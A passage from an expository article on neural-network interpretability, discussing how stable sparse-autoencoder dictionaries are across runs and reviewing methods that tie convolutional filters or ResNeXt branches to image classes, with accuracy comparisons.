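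Another objection is that dictionaries vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximise overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and only 30 per cent for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others.

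If these rates held for an image classifier, and path members were typical of the dictionary, only about four directions in a path of ten would have close counterparts in a second run (based on the 42 per cent figure). Discarding the rest could mean losing interpretable directions, since Paulo and Belrose found that many features specific to one run were easy to interpret.

There are partial replies to this objection. The shares of features in common were measured in language models, and they depended on the method. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable than those with TopK, longer training raised the overlap, and larger dictionaries lowered it. Earlier work that Paulo and Belrose cite found over 90 per cent of features shared in smaller dictionaries for GPT-2. For vision, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Archetypal SAE, a 2025 method by Fel and colleagues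 designed to make dictionaries stable in large models. But adding data may not be enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

Two dictionaries can also both be accurate. A dictionary with directions for whole cars and buses would rebuild photographs of whole vehicles as well as one with directions for wheels, bonnets and windows. The car and bus paths would have an overlap of zero in the first dictionary and 1/3 in the second. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. On that view, a claim that two classes share a direction should specify the dictionary, and it is more convincing if it still holds after the dictionary is retrained.

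Hesse and colleagues also point to a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". This claim matters because an untrained network has learned no concepts. One possible explanation is that random weights preserve some of the input's structure, so similar inputs produce similar activations. A direction could then respond to a recognisable group of images without any training.

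The objection is serious when the evidence is how interpretable features look. In the vision-transformer study, the researchers and 16 people outside the field rated features as more interpretable than neurons, without knowing which were which. Applying the same procedure to an untrained copy of the network would show how much of this difference comes from what the network learned, which the comparison doesn't show.

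Evidence from interventions is less vulnerable. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that coherent images alone may not show that a feature affects the model's behaviour, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses to test. The graffiti experiment passes such a test. An untrained network could not tell freight cars from graffiti, so removing a direction could not have meaningfully improved its ability to do so.

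### Assigning branches to classes by a code

Learned directions add a step of interpretation after a network is trained. Avranas and Kountouris (2022), in *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt*, avoid this step by choosing the paths before training. They start from ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet whose blocks each sum the outputs of parallel branches. In the later blocks, every class gets a codeword, a row of ones and zeros that marks the branches it should use. For ImageNet, each class is assigned 8 of the 32 branches in the last three blocks and can use all branches in the early blocks.

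An algorithm chooses the codewords so that each branch serves about the same number of classes and any two classes differ in as many branches as possible. It takes no account of what the classes mean. During training, an additional loss enforces the code in each of these blocks:

coding loss = (1/N) Σ (r × Eₙ − wₙ)⁴

N is the number of branches, r is the fraction of them assigned to each class, and wₙ is 1 if branch n is assigned to the image's class and 0 otherwise. Eₙ is the energy of branch n, the average of its squared outputs, scaled so that the energies of all branches add up to N. If three of ten branches are assigned to the class, the loss is zero when each of the three has an energy of 10/3 and the others have zero energy.

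The fourth power tolerates small departures from the code. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 94.4 per cent accuracy with the fourth power, 93.1 per cent with a square and 87.1 per cent with the absolute difference, so stricter enforcement evidently lowers accuracy. The fourth-power version was still more accurate than an ordinary ResNeXt, but some of that gain may come from switching off branches at random during training, which Avranas and Kountouris also do.

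To test whether a class's branches work alone, Avranas and Kountouris removed all the others and kept only the output for that class. The reduced networks needed no retraining and had between 27 and 38 per cent of the original parameters. On CIFAR-10, on average, 93 per cent of the images a reduced network accepted belonged to the right class, and it accepted 77 per cent of the images of that class. The corresponding figures for an ordinary ResNeXt cut in the same way were 13 and 56 per cent. For ImageNet, they tested each reduced network against 450 images of other classes instead of the available 49,950. They note that against the full set, even a 1 per cent error rate would produce about 500 false alarms for 50 true images.

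Another experiment shows that a class can depend on branches that are supposed to be silent. When the blocks concatenated the branches' outputs instead of adding them, the reduced networks performed poorly, and less than 20 per cent of their acceptances were correct. Avranas and Kountouris explain that the next block can then detect which branches are silent and use that information. A path that lists only active units would miss this dependence.

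### Choosing filters for each image and tying filters to classes

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, let the network learn its own assignment. They add a small module to almost every convolutional layer. It looks at the layer's input and decides, for each filter, whether to use it on this image. Three additional losses shape the decisions:

- A mutual information loss makes it possible to predict the image's class from the list of selected filters.
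- A second loss makes the strength of each filter's output match whether the module selected it.
- A sparsity loss limits how many filters are in use.

Li and colleagues show that images of different classes have different paths, as Wang and colleagues found for ordinary networks, but here the mutual information loss directly rewards such differences during training. In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 with all three losses, about 30 per cent of the filters were active for some images and not others, 35 per cent were never active and 34 per cent were always active. With the sparsity loss alone, only 0.24 per cent varied between images, so the network had mostly learned to discard the same filters for every image.

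Filters that are always active remain a problem for the semantic reading. In the last convolutional layer of the decoupled VGG-16, 60 filters were active for all 50,000 validation images, so every pair of classes shares them. Li and colleagues think the network is too narrow to avoid filters that encode several concepts. The selected filters do work without the others, since the network processes each image using only those filters and the modules that select them. VGG-16 needed less than a third of its usual calculations and lost almost no accuracy. But the method produces a subnetwork for each image, not a separate classifier for each class.

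Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, work only on the last convolutional layer. They learn a table of gates between 0 and 1, with a row for each class and a column for each filter. Training alternates between an ordinary mode and one that multiplies each filter's output by its gate for the image's correct class. A penalty applies if the gates add up to more than a set limit, and every filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class.

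On CIFAR-10, this gave every filter exactly one class. On ImageNet, the gates of an average filter added up to about 1.6 (both figures are calculated from the published densities). The last convolutional layer had 512 filters for 1,000 classes, so the gates of an average class added up to about 0.8 of a filter.

Liang and colleagues remove the gates when they test the network, because the network uses the correct label to apply them. Opening only the tench filters, for example, would reveal that the label is tench, so a test with the gates in place could not show whether a class's filters work alone.

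The table compares the accuracy of the three designs with that of the ordinary networks.

| Method | Network and images | Ordinary | Assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avranas and Kountouris | ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-10 | 93.66% | 94.41% |
| | ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-100 | 76.86% | 78.76% |
| | ResNeXt-50, ImageNet | 79.50% | 80.24% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.17% | 93.08% |
| | VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 71.51% |
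| | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.76% | 67.62% |
| Liang and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.76% | 67.84% |
| | ResNet-152, six animals from PASCAL VOC | 84.47% | 85.18% |

Assigning channels usually reduces accuracy little or not at all. The two methods that used ResNet-18 on ImageNet each lost about two percentage points. The class-specific filter method may have lost accuracy because it had too few filters. In the other method, Li and colleagues also halved the network's calculations, which may have contributed to the loss. Coded ResNeXt gained accuracy on ImageNet, but it lets many classes share each branch.

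### Who uses a channel and what it detects

This sharing makes Coded ResNeXt a useful counterexample to the semantic reading. In its last ImageNet blocks, each class uses eight of 32 branches, so each branch serves about 250 classes, and two classes share two branches on average (8 × 8 / 32). Classes share a branch because of the code, not the content of their images. A branch may well have learned something useful to many of its classes, but its place on their paths is not evidence of that. The network was also more accurate than the ordinary version, so unrelated classes can share components without an obvious loss of accuracy. These results do not show that ordinary training groups classes as arbitrarily.

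Reserving a filter for a single class removes one source of ambiguity, since the filter can no longer be used for clocks in one image and cauliflowers in another. It can still detect the wrong thing, such as the anglers' hands in the tench photographs. It could also be polysemantic even though only one class uses it. A filter for acoustic guitars, for example, might detect singers on a stage in some photographs and the sound hole of a guitar in others.

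Strict assignment can also hide concepts that classes share. If cars and buses each have their own filters, the network may detect wheels once for each class, or detect them in a lower layer that both use. In either case, the class paths in the assigned layer would not overlap. Liang and colleagues allow for this by letting similar classes share filters, and they suggest that the learned gates can reveal similarities between classes. Because the gates are learned, a shared filter there is better evidence of similarity than a shared branch in Coded ResNeXt, but it does not show what the classes have in common.

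Decoupling made the paths differ clearly by class, but measurements show at most a modest change in what the filters detect. Li and colleagues scored each filter by how often its activations overlapped with its best-matching labelled concept, counting an overlap of only 1 per cent of the combined area as a match. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the average score rose from 0.079 to 0.088, so the average filter still matched its best concept in fewer than one image in ten.

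Li and colleagues got their most direct evidence for a shared concept by placing black blocks over the wheels in photographs of cars, bicycles and motorcycles. This switched off several filters in the twelfth convolutional layer of VGG-16. In the car photographs, these included filters 131, 410 and 474, which responded to different parts of the wheel. Only filter 410 switched off for all three kinds of vehicle, and they conclude that it responds to the texture and shape of wheels.

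Path membership cannot replace this kind of test, but the test needs the same controls as painting out lettering. Filter 410 should stay on when blocks of the same size cover other parts of the vehicles, and stay off in photographs without wheels.
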